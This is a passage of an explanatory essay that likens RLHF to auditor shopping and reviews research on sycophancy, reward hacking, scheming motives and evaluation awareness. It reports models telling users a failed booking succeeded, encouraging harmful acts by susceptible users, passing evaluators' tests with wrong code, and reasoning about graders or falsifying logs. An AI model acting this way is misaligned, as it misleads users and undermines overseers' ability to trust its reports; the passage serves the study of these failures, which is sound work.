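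Selection and adaptation can also occur together within a single firm. Arthur Andersen's founder once refused a demand, saying he wouldn't do it for all the money in the city of Chicago. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) describe how the firm's Professional Standards Group later lost influence while its salesmen gained it, and new recruits learned that Andersen was its clients' business partner. A shift of influence from strict people to accommodating ones is selection inside the firm. A recruit who comes to see clients as partners is adapting, and may not notice. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction", because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

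Selection can also cause adaptation, as it did at Dunn, which changed only after losing a client. In the invented market of a thousand companies, selection alone brought the lenient share to 75%. Suppose that each year, after clients have moved, auditors who together hold a tenth of the remaining strict business become lenient because they have seen strict auditors lose clients. The lenient share then settles at about 88%. The number of companies changing auditor each year falls from 75 to about 62, because fewer have a strict auditor to leave. A regulator who judged the market by the number of auditor changes would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

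## Training on approval as selection among outputs

A company that shops for an auditor chooses among overseers without changing its accounts, whereas RLHF keeps the same raters and selects among outputs. If those raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, answers of that kind become more common.

| | Auditor shopping | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The company and its accounts | The raters, and the reward model trained on their choices |
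| What varies | Auditors, some more lenient than others | The policy's possible answers to a prompt |
| What selects | The company's decisions to keep or dismiss an auditor | The reward model's scores |
| What the winners gain | Clients | Probability |
| Who has a purpose | Managers often want a clean opinion, while the auditor may only want to do its job | Developers want good answers and raters want to pick them out, but nobody need want agreement with false beliefs |

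The last row matters most for the question of intent, because an RLHF developer can want accurate answers, hire raters who want the same, and still produce a policy that agrees with people's mistakes.

A rater can also become a worse overseer without changing. Suppose a rater always spots crude flattery but always misses polite agreement with a false belief. While the policy's sycophancy is mostly crude, the rater catches most of it. If training removes the crude kind and leaves the polite kind, the same rater catches almost none.

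### How reward changes the mix of answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what an idealised form of RLHF does to the share of sycophantic answers. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the base policy, which is the policy before RLHF. For each prompt, the solution is:

new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(βr) / Z

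Here r is the answer's reward, and β (beta) measures how heavily training weights reward relative to the drift penalty. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

To apply this to sycophancy, let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for any other answer. The share of agreeing answers then changes by:

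Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the base policy's answers. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers carry more weight on average than the others, and less common if they carry less.

Suppose a user thinks that unused muscle turns into fat, and 20% of the base policy's answers agree. The reward model gives each of these one unit more than it gives an answer that corrects the user. Only differences in reward matter, so let the correcting answers have a reward of 0. At β = 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of e, about 2.72, and a correcting answer has a weight of 1:

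Z = 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34

Cov = 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.275

The share of agreeing answers rises by 0.275/1.34, or about 20 percentage points, to 40%. The next table also includes the case where only one answer in a thousand agrees at first.

| β | Share that agrees, starting from 20% | Share that agrees, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% |
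| 8 | 99.9% | 75% |

Selection pressure that makes a fairly common behaviour dominant barely affects a rare one, and a behaviour with a base probability of zero would stay at zero however well it scored. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect also nearly disappears if the base policy is confident enough to stick to its own answer whatever the user believes, because there is almost no variation to select from.

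Their result has exactly the form of the selection term in Price's equation, though they don't compare it with evolution. Answers correspond to auditors, agreement to leniency, the weight e^(βr) to an auditor's growth, and Z to the average growth. Price's other term, for changes within individuals, is zero here because each answer is a fixed piece of text. Training changes an answer's probability, but not whether it agrees with a false belief.

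The resemblance extends to how selection unfolds over time. Biologists' standard model of selection without mutation is the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) gives the solution: after time t, each type has its initial share multiplied by e^(t × fitness), rescaled so the shares sum to one. The paper is about evolutionary algorithms rather than RLHF, but its solution is the ideal RLHF policy with reward as fitness and β as time.

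### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy at all. In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Let U be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer beats the other N − 1 with probability U^(N−1), and Shapira and colleagues show that the share of agreeing answers changes by:

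N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

When N = 10, the highest-scoring answer becomes ten times as likely as before, and an answer in the middle of the range becomes about fifty times less likely. This formula is exact for best-of-N, but training only approaches the ideal that the earlier formula describes.

In ratings shopping, an issuer gets ratings of one bond from several agencies and keeps the highest. Best-of-N also keeps the highest score, but the scores come from one reward model rating several answers. If ten answers were equally good and the reward model's errors behaved like the bond raters' errors, the highest score would be too high by the same 1.54σ on average.

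### How raters' bias gets into the reward

Optimisation can amplify a reward model's preference for agreement, but Shapira and colleagues trace the preference itself to the raters. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the usual kind, the gap between two answers' rewards determines how often a rater is expected to prefer one to the other. A gap of 0 means half the time, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. In the muscle example, the gap is 1, so raters would pick the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons.

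Raters can be much less biased than that and produce the same result. If they pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.2, but at β = 5 the share of agreeing answers still rises from 20% to 40%. Careful raters whose errors lean only slightly one way don't guarantee an accurate policy if training optimizes strongly enough for their approval.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter for this gap. With unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap equals the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If the reward model fits less well, the conclusion still holds as long as the bias is large compared with the errors of fit.

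Win rates can be a misleading guide to average reward, because log-odds give extra weight to heavy defeats. Suppose four in five agreeing answers are polite and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the fifth is crude and wins only 5% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 53% of comparisons, but agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward than corrections. Very weak optimization therefore makes agreement a little rarer. At β = 1, with all corrections equally rewarded, agreement instead rises from 20% to 27% of all answers. Polite agreement grows from 16% to 27%, while crude agreement falls from 4% to 0.2%.

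Selecting outputs by approval removes the errors that raters catch, so the errors that remain are the ones they miss. This may help explain why evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers after RLHF.

Stronger selection doesn't always mean more sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few excellent corrections earn very high rewards. If agreeing answers always earn 1, and corrections earn 0 except for one in a hundred that earns 3, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 36% at β = 1. It then falls to 27% at β = 2 and 6% at β = 3, as the excellent corrections become the majority. Developers would benefit from making sure that raters recognise outstanding corrections, even if these are rare.

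Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find the agreeing answer kinder to the user or because they hold the same belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because a user with a misconception will then be judging corrections of it, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks like those behind the withdrawn GPT-4o update are a riskier signal than independent raters' choices.

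### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions from existing tests and added text in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

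Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the first answer. The figure was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so training on those prompts should make a policy less sycophantic.

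The best-of-N results supported this. As N grew, answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after training with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, than before.

The best-of-N result is less surprising than it looks, because the same reward model sorted the prompts into two groups and chose the winning answers. It mainly shows that a preference measured on deliberately agreeable or corrective answers carries over to ordinary ones. The study also started from finished reward models and did not examine the raters behind them, so the link from raters' bias to reward depends on the mathematical argument.

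Style may account for part of the 30–40%. The researchers produced the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, which probably made the answers more encouraging as well as wrong, and they didn't control for length or warmth. A reward model that gave higher scores to encouraging answers would therefore seem to reward agreement, although a user with a false belief would be misled either way.

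### Where training departs from natural selection

Real training approaches the ideal policy in many small steps and may never reach it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) explains when those steps exactly follow the replicator equation for a policy made up of fixed behaviours, where training changes only how often each one appears. The match is exact if training follows the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. Ordinary gradient training measures a step by how much it changes the policy's parameters, which gives a "warped" version of the equation, but the best-rewarded behaviour takes over in both cases.

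The warping greatly affects how long this takes for a rare behaviour. Suppose one of two behaviours has a constant advantage in reward. Under the replicator equation, climbing from 0.1% to 20% takes it about 2.8 times as long as climbing from 20% to 65%. Under ordinary gradient training, the first climb takes about 110 times as long as the second, because the push on each behaviour is proportional to how common it already is.

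*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the replicator equation as the limit of a learning rule as its steps shrink to zero, and credits a version of this result to Börgers and Sarin (1997). Whether training matches the equation also depends on the learning rule, because the ordinary gradient is warped even when its steps are infinitely small. The same paper pairs training that rewards variety with an equation that adds mutation to selection.

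Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a more general connection. In natural selection, the change in average traits is the slope of fitness multiplied by a matrix of the traits' variances and covariances. Many learning algorithms have the same form but use a different matrix, because they update one set of parameters rather than a population. Some also use momentum, which carries earlier steps forward, and Frank puts this outside the selection term. He calls his law a notational partition of change, so it can't by itself show that training is a kind of selection. In RLHF, the population under selection is the policy's range of answers, since developers normally train one network rather than selecting among thousands.

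There is now evidence from a large model that such equations predict real training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about 500 billion parameters and gives this rule for how a behaviour's log-odds change during reinforcement learning:

rate of change = 2kgp(1 − p)

Here p is the behaviour's current share, g is its advantage in reward, and k is a constant of the training recipe. This has the form of the warped equation, since the factor p(1 − p) makes rare behaviours change slowly. The developers fitted k on a single run and measured everything else before training began. Across 318 runs, a related equation's predictions of gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best result the model could reach in several attempts. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether faults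 such as unnecessary formatting would become more or less common under different rewards.

A correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, and the rewards came from automated checks and AI judges, some of them calibrated to human judgments. Still, this is good evidence that a behaviour's starting share and its advantage in reward matter in practice as well as in theory. Reflection AI also discarded questions on which all sixteen sampled answers earned the same reward, which left no difference for selection to act on.

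### Effects on other prompts

Making one answer more probable also changes the policy's answers to other prompts, because the same parameters produce all of them. The ideal formula leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately. Keeping a lenient auditor has no similar effect on how other auditors judge.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a small model to show how far such effects can go. They taught it to answer multiple-choice questions under two names. As Alice, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as Bob it did the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. They then trained the model only on questions labelled A. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero because it now almost always responded as Alice, who refused B questions, and not because it had forgotten the answers.

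Selection explains this result only if training selects whole patterns of behaviour rather than single answers. If agreeing with users were part of such a pattern, approval for agreeing about films could make a policy agree more about medicines, even on prompts no rater had seen. The researchers created Alice and Bob deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has effects like this.

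### Making rare behaviour common

Selection can also go much further over several rounds than in one. If developers use the policy from each round as the base policy for the next, four rounds at β = 2 have the same effect as one round at β = 8. Agreement that began in one answer in a thousand would then appear in 75% of answers, provided that agreement kept receiving a higher reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues produced a milder version of this. They first trained a model on a mixture of three behaviours. One of these, shown in 5% of the examples, was to answer questions labelled with any year up to 2026 and refuse later ones. After one round of reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 and another on questions labelled 2026, that behaviour accounted for 96% of responses. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because none of the three behaviours included answering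 them.

Selection acts only on traits that already exist. Otwinowski and LaMont point out that it "does not introduce any new phenotypes", which come from mutation and recombination. Reflection AI ran into the same limit when it wanted its model to admit when it didn't know the answer to a factual question. The model rarely did so, which left reinforcement learning with almost no such answers to reward. The developers therefore first trained it on examples, two-thirds of which were responses declining to answer.

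Gradient training can nevertheless produce answers that the base policy would almost never give. A long, technical and persuasive defence of a false claim might have a base probability of one in 10²⁰. Raising that to one half in a single step would require a reward advantage that, multiplied by β, is about 46. But training could raise it in stages, first making a confident tone more common, then technical detail, then arguments that combine the two. Each stage would supply variation for the next to select from, much as mutation does in evolution. A low starting probability is therefore less reassuring after many rounds of training than after one.

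The comparison also assumes that the raters and the reward model stay fixed, which is true only for a while. Reflection AI changed one of its scoring schemes after the policy began to exploit how an AI judge inferred confidence from wording. Such changes can correct a bias, but Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that policies and their evaluators often adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. Human raters would be adapting if they came to accept a style because the policy kept showing it to them.

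### Choosing the evaluation too

Some AI developers select evaluations as well as outputs, and theory offers less guidance on this case. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) points out that the mathematics linking reinforcement learning to the replicator equation had not covered agents that choose their partners. Such choices change which opponents an agent faces, and so what it learns.

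The clearest example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the organisers let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions and keeping the best added about 100 points to a developer's score.

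Some of that gain can be real, because versions differ in quality and a developer may release the best one. The rest is luck, as it is when an issuer picks the highest of ten bond ratings. Readers of the leaderboard couldn't subtract the luck because they didn't know how many versions a developer had tried. They also couldn't be sure that the version with the published score was the one available to the public.

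Developers can also train on data from the leaderboard, which selects for the kind of answers its voters like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the resulting model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

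Publishing only the best score looks more deliberate than ordinary RLHF, because the developer knows that it has left out the others. The organisers' intent is less clear. Singh and colleagues think that some of the problems may have built up gradually, as the organisers made one concession after another to large developers. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely its own model appeared there. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the estimates, but it doesn't account for the private testing.

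Developers also choose their raters, and this is where RLHF most resembles a company hiring its own auditor. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the researchers screened candidates. Each candidate flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompts, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. They aimed for about 75% agreement on both tasks but did not treat this as a strict cutoff.

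The screening selected raters who agreed with the researchers, not raters who approved of the model. It would have made the raters more accurate if the researchers judged well, but if the researchers had a blind spot, it would have favoured raters who shared it. Averaging over 40 people wouldn't have removed that error. The stated purpose was to find people who would notice sensitive content, which hardly suggests that the researchers wanted lenient raters.

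A different screening rule could produce leniency without anyone wanting it. Suppose a developer stops hiring raters who often disagree with the current reward model, because it takes disagreement as a sign of careless work. It would lose some careless raters, but also those who had noticed a new flaw in the policy that the reward model did not detect. The developer would be replacing strict overseers while believing it was improving quality, much as Birch's directors may have thought they were only avoiding slow and unpleasant audits. Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether this happens. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect their training data, reports that OpenAI gave no further information about hiring or selecting raters for GPT-4 and later work.

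## When a selected model manipulates on purpose

A policy that has learned to agree with false beliefs may do so to win approval or out of habit. The covariance result predicts the same share of agreeing answers in both cases. The policy manipulates its raters only if it agrees to win approval, because its behaviour then depends on that aim.

The difference becomes visible if developers bring in a new rater who rewards corrections. A policy that agrees out of habit will keep agreeing until further training removes the habit, while a policy that has approval as its goal, and has information about the new rater, will start correcting people at once. This second policy may also go back to agreeing as soon as that rater leaves.

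### Intent without a mind

People often mean several things at once when they call behaviour manipulative. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) separate incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the system's reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour comes from reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them. Harm means, roughly, that the person is worse off than they would have been otherwise.

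On this account, a chess program can intend to capture a queen whether or not it feels anything. Carroll and colleagues make no claim about a system's mind or moral status, and they hold its designers responsible for what it does regardless.

Manipulation is covert, whereas people who are persuaded or coerced know about the influence, and accept it only if they are persuaded. It is less clear whether manipulation has to harm the person. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people can't be bothered to opt out, and it isn't obvious that this harms them. Manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention recent crashes that really happened.

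An incentive to manipulate doesn't show that a system manipulates. The system may never act on the incentive because it lacks the data or the ability, or because training produced another strategy first. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a language model may imitate manipulative characters in the text it learned from. Nearly every system trained on human approval has some incentive to influence the people who give that approval, so if the incentive were enough, even a policy that corrected every mistake would count as a manipulator.

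Carroll and colleagues are undecided about including intent in the definition, because nobody agrees on how to measure it. But a system tries many things at random during training, and a definition without intent would count a single harmful experiment as manipulation. Legal definitions of market manipulation also differ on this point, with intent required in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

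### A test for intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent precisely enough to test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

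In symbols, π is what the agent does, π̂ is an alternative, U is how well things go for the agent, and E is an average over what might happen. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. That last condition keeps side effects out.

Suppose a system values only approval, which counts as 1. It expects the user who thinks that unused muscle turns into fat to approve 73% of the time if it agrees and 27% of the time if it corrects them. If correcting were guaranteed to bring the approval that agreeing would have brought, it would also be worth 0.73, and the system would have no reason to prefer agreeing. The system therefore intends to gain approval. If the user were guaranteed to keep the false belief, correcting would still be worth only 0.27, and the system would still agree. The user's continuing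 mistake is therefore a side effect, like Alice's car.

A system that uses a misleading argument to convince an undecided rater intends the false belief as a step towards approval, because it could leave the argument out and do just as well if the rater were sure to be convinced anyway. Flattery can serve the same goal, but without the aim of making someone believe something false.

Ward and colleagues also give a version that requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. A researcher makes an outcome certain, whatever the agent does, and sees whether the agent's behaviour changes. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

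The test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach them. The added sentence was meant only to establish that the user already had this knowledge, but by naming the explosive, it probably also made GPT-4 recognize what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm.

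Guaranteeing approval has another weakness as a test of intent. A system that is sure of approval has no reason either to keep agreeing or to stop, so it might carry on through inertia. Ward and colleagues' proof that behaviour reveals intent assumes an ideal agent that breaks such ties in a particular way. Reversing what the rater likes is a better test, because the system then loses approval if it carries on as before.

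### Two inferences that fail

Gradient descent isn't trying to do anything, but it can produce a policy that is, so a policy could be trying to win approval. Rewarding approval doesn't guarantee that the resulting system wants approval, however. A simple video game called CoinRun illustrates both points.

In CoinRun, an agent runs through a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they later put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept heading for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin, although nothing else had earned it a reward. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, went for the coin wherever it was and did not head for the end of the level when the coin was right in front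 of it. By the same test, this agent did intend to get the coin, although the training method selected behaviour without foresight in both cases.

Natural selection is the more familiar example. It has no plans, but it produced people, who do.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains why rewarding something need not make a system want it. Turner is writing about policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. In their simplest form, they change the network's parameters, θ, by

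Δθ ∝ G × ∇ log π(answer)

Here ∇ log π(answer) is the direction that makes the answer more probable, and G is the reward that followed the answer. The reward sets the size of the step and whether it goes along that direction or against it. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as input or represent it for this to work.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without the task to doing the task without the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza. A policy that agrees with users because agreement once earned reward has not shown this preference.

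Turner goes further and expects that such training won't produce agents that mainly value reward. The argument doesn't establish this, because reward strengthens whatever computation led to a high score, which can include working out what the rater wants and supplying it. A network that can do this may come to rely on it. The essay also leaves out systems such as AlphaZero, which plan by searching for the moves they rate highest.

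### Motives that look alike in training

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to predict what motives training will favour. It treats a motive as something inside the model that gains influence when the actions it leads to earn reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that could all do about equally well. Each would agree with the user about muscle and fat:

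- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as high reward. It agrees because it expects agreement to score well.
- A schemer has some later goal, and wants to be selected because that will help it reach the goal. It also agrees because of the score, but only as a means.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as backing up confident users, sounding warm and writing at length. It agrees without considering the score at all.

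Investors have the same difficulty with Carver and Dunn, since a sincere approval and a calculated one look alike.

All three families earn about the same reward, so other factors must determine which one training produces. A single goal that works everywhere may be simpler for a network to learn than a bundle of habits, and habits help little on a new kind of task. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few habits may be enough. A schemer also needs extra reasoning to seek reward only while doing so serves its goal. If that reasoning never makes a difference in training, it may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

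A common counterargument is that many long-term goals would lead to scheming, while few goals count as fitness-seeking. Counting goals is not much use unless we also know which ones networks learn easily, and nobody has a reliable account of that. This gap seriously weakens the model as a forecast. The model is still useful as a list of possibilities, because it shows that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of motive.

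The model also leaves out reflection. A capable system might reconsider its aims, or pick up new ones from shared notes and other copies of itself, much as people pick up aims from their culture. Mallen accepts that this could be the main source of an AI system's motives. Current AI systems also don't behave as if selection were complete. They never try many of the tricks that would earn more reward, so training can't reinforce them, and what the systems learned from ordinary text still influences them a good deal. Their motives may be messier than any of the three families.

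### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues, who found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, ran two further versions of their experiment. One used a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other, models wrote programs, and computing students had ten minutes to judge each one.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
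|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more correct in any of the three versions. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, about 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

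The programming version shows most clearly how this can happen. In a pilot study, people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. After training, even wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and had an error that was easy to find.

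A habit is enough to explain this. The evaluators wrote simple tests, so the reward favoured programs that passed simple tests. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. In the question-answering versions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, but this could also be a style that earned reward. Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended, meaning that the developers didn't intend it. They never varied what the model believed about its evaluators, so the experiment can't show whether the model was trying to mislead them.

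Wen and colleagues did try a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, and a probe had caught that code almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues' improved version of the probe did little better than guessing on the model from ordinary RLHF. This doesn't mean that the RLHF model lacked intent, because the probe may have picked up something peculiar to the deliberately trained model, and a flaw can be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to motive.

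### Answers aimed at susceptible users

A model that picks out its victims looks much more like a manipulator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, which they couldn't check.

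In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist. Some said they wanted to do something harmful and gave a thumbs-up if the model encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Each conversation began with background on the user, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

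Selection can produce this targeting without any aim. The ideal RLHF formula treats each prompt separately, so encouragement becomes more common on prompts where it earns reward and less common elsewhere. In training, users who showed signs of dependence always liked encouragement, so a habit of encouraging such users would look exactly like a plan to please them. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need dependent users who had given the model evidence that they disliked encouragement.

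Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model then didn't learn to lie about the booking, but it did learn to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such weather. Selection can explain this change without assuming that the model had a single aim throughout, because when the best-rewarded behaviour is removed, selection favours the next best.

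The model's written reasoning was more suggestive of intent. Williams and colleagues let a model trained with 10% susceptible users write private notes before it replied. In them, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. The model hadn't written notes during training, so nobody had rewarded the excuses directly. The researchers were reluctant to treat the notes as proof of intent, since a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

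The researchers expect paid raters to be harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it and so can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. That protection disappears if raters chat with the model themselves. The study had no real users. Models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, but all were far weaker than 2026 models.

### What newer models write about their graders

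Newer models reason at length before they answer, and sometimes they write about who will score them. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this in a March 2026 post for OpenAI, using checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from the development of its o3 model. The checkpoints came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training.

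On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage. Broader reasoning about how the task might be scored or monitored also became more common, on both alignment and ability tests. In one test, the model discussed how to "maximize final reward". Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred on a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

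One comparison suggests that this was more than a verbal habit, and that the reasoning depended on what the model stood to lose by doing well. When the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would stop its release, it wrote more and more about being evaluated during training. This increase did not appear when they said instead that scoring below that level would stop its release.

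It is less clear whether this reasoning about oversight drove the model's behaviour. In a test that asked the model to report its answers to a safety board, the reasoning increased greatly during training, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Commenting on the LessWrong version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of its authors described the reasoning as "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted as it did.

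The absence of such reasoning is no easier to interpret. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of answers in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. On an impossible coding task, the same reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Reviewers confirmed it in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies from everyday use.

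A critic in a LessWrong discussion, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questioned whether the category makes sense, because any capable model has to consider where its input came from, which makes it hard to say which thoughts lie outside the scenario. That seems a fair complaint about the definition. One of the researchers replied that the models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and pointed to a later experiment that tested this directly.

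### Changing what the model believes about the grader

In that experiment, a late checkpoint received a request for a random odd number. Next to the request was what looked like stray data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs by training it further on invented articles and textbooks that presented some claim about graders as true. They didn't want to rely on prompts, because a model may distrust what it finds in one.

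Teaching the model a single fact wouldn't have been enough. Suppose the documents imply that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and the model starts using more of them. It might be trying to please the grader. It might also have concluded that users like them too, or the documents might simply have brought them to mind. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of the model:

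| | Grader prefers | User prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | List comprehensions | Ordinary loops |
| Copy B | Ordinary loops | List comprehensions |

The grader gap is how often the model uses list comprehensions in copy A minus how often it uses them in copy B. If it uses them 70% of the time in copy A and 30% in copy B, the gap is 40 points, and the model tends to side with the grader. The gap would be zero for a model with a fixed habit and negative for one that sided with the user.

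The grader gap tended to grow over o3's capability training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the corresponding gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. So the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. What the copies had learned made little difference to their honesty early in training but a large difference late in training. A test about falsifying reports gave the same result.

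This is much better evidence of intent than the two 2024 experiments provide, because a fixed habit of honesty or dishonesty wouldn't depend on what the model believes about graders. The method also worked well on models whose motives the researchers had some reason to know. When they trained models to defer to one party, the largest gap on short programming tasks favoured that party. The gap was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards, and 33 points for the unmodified model.

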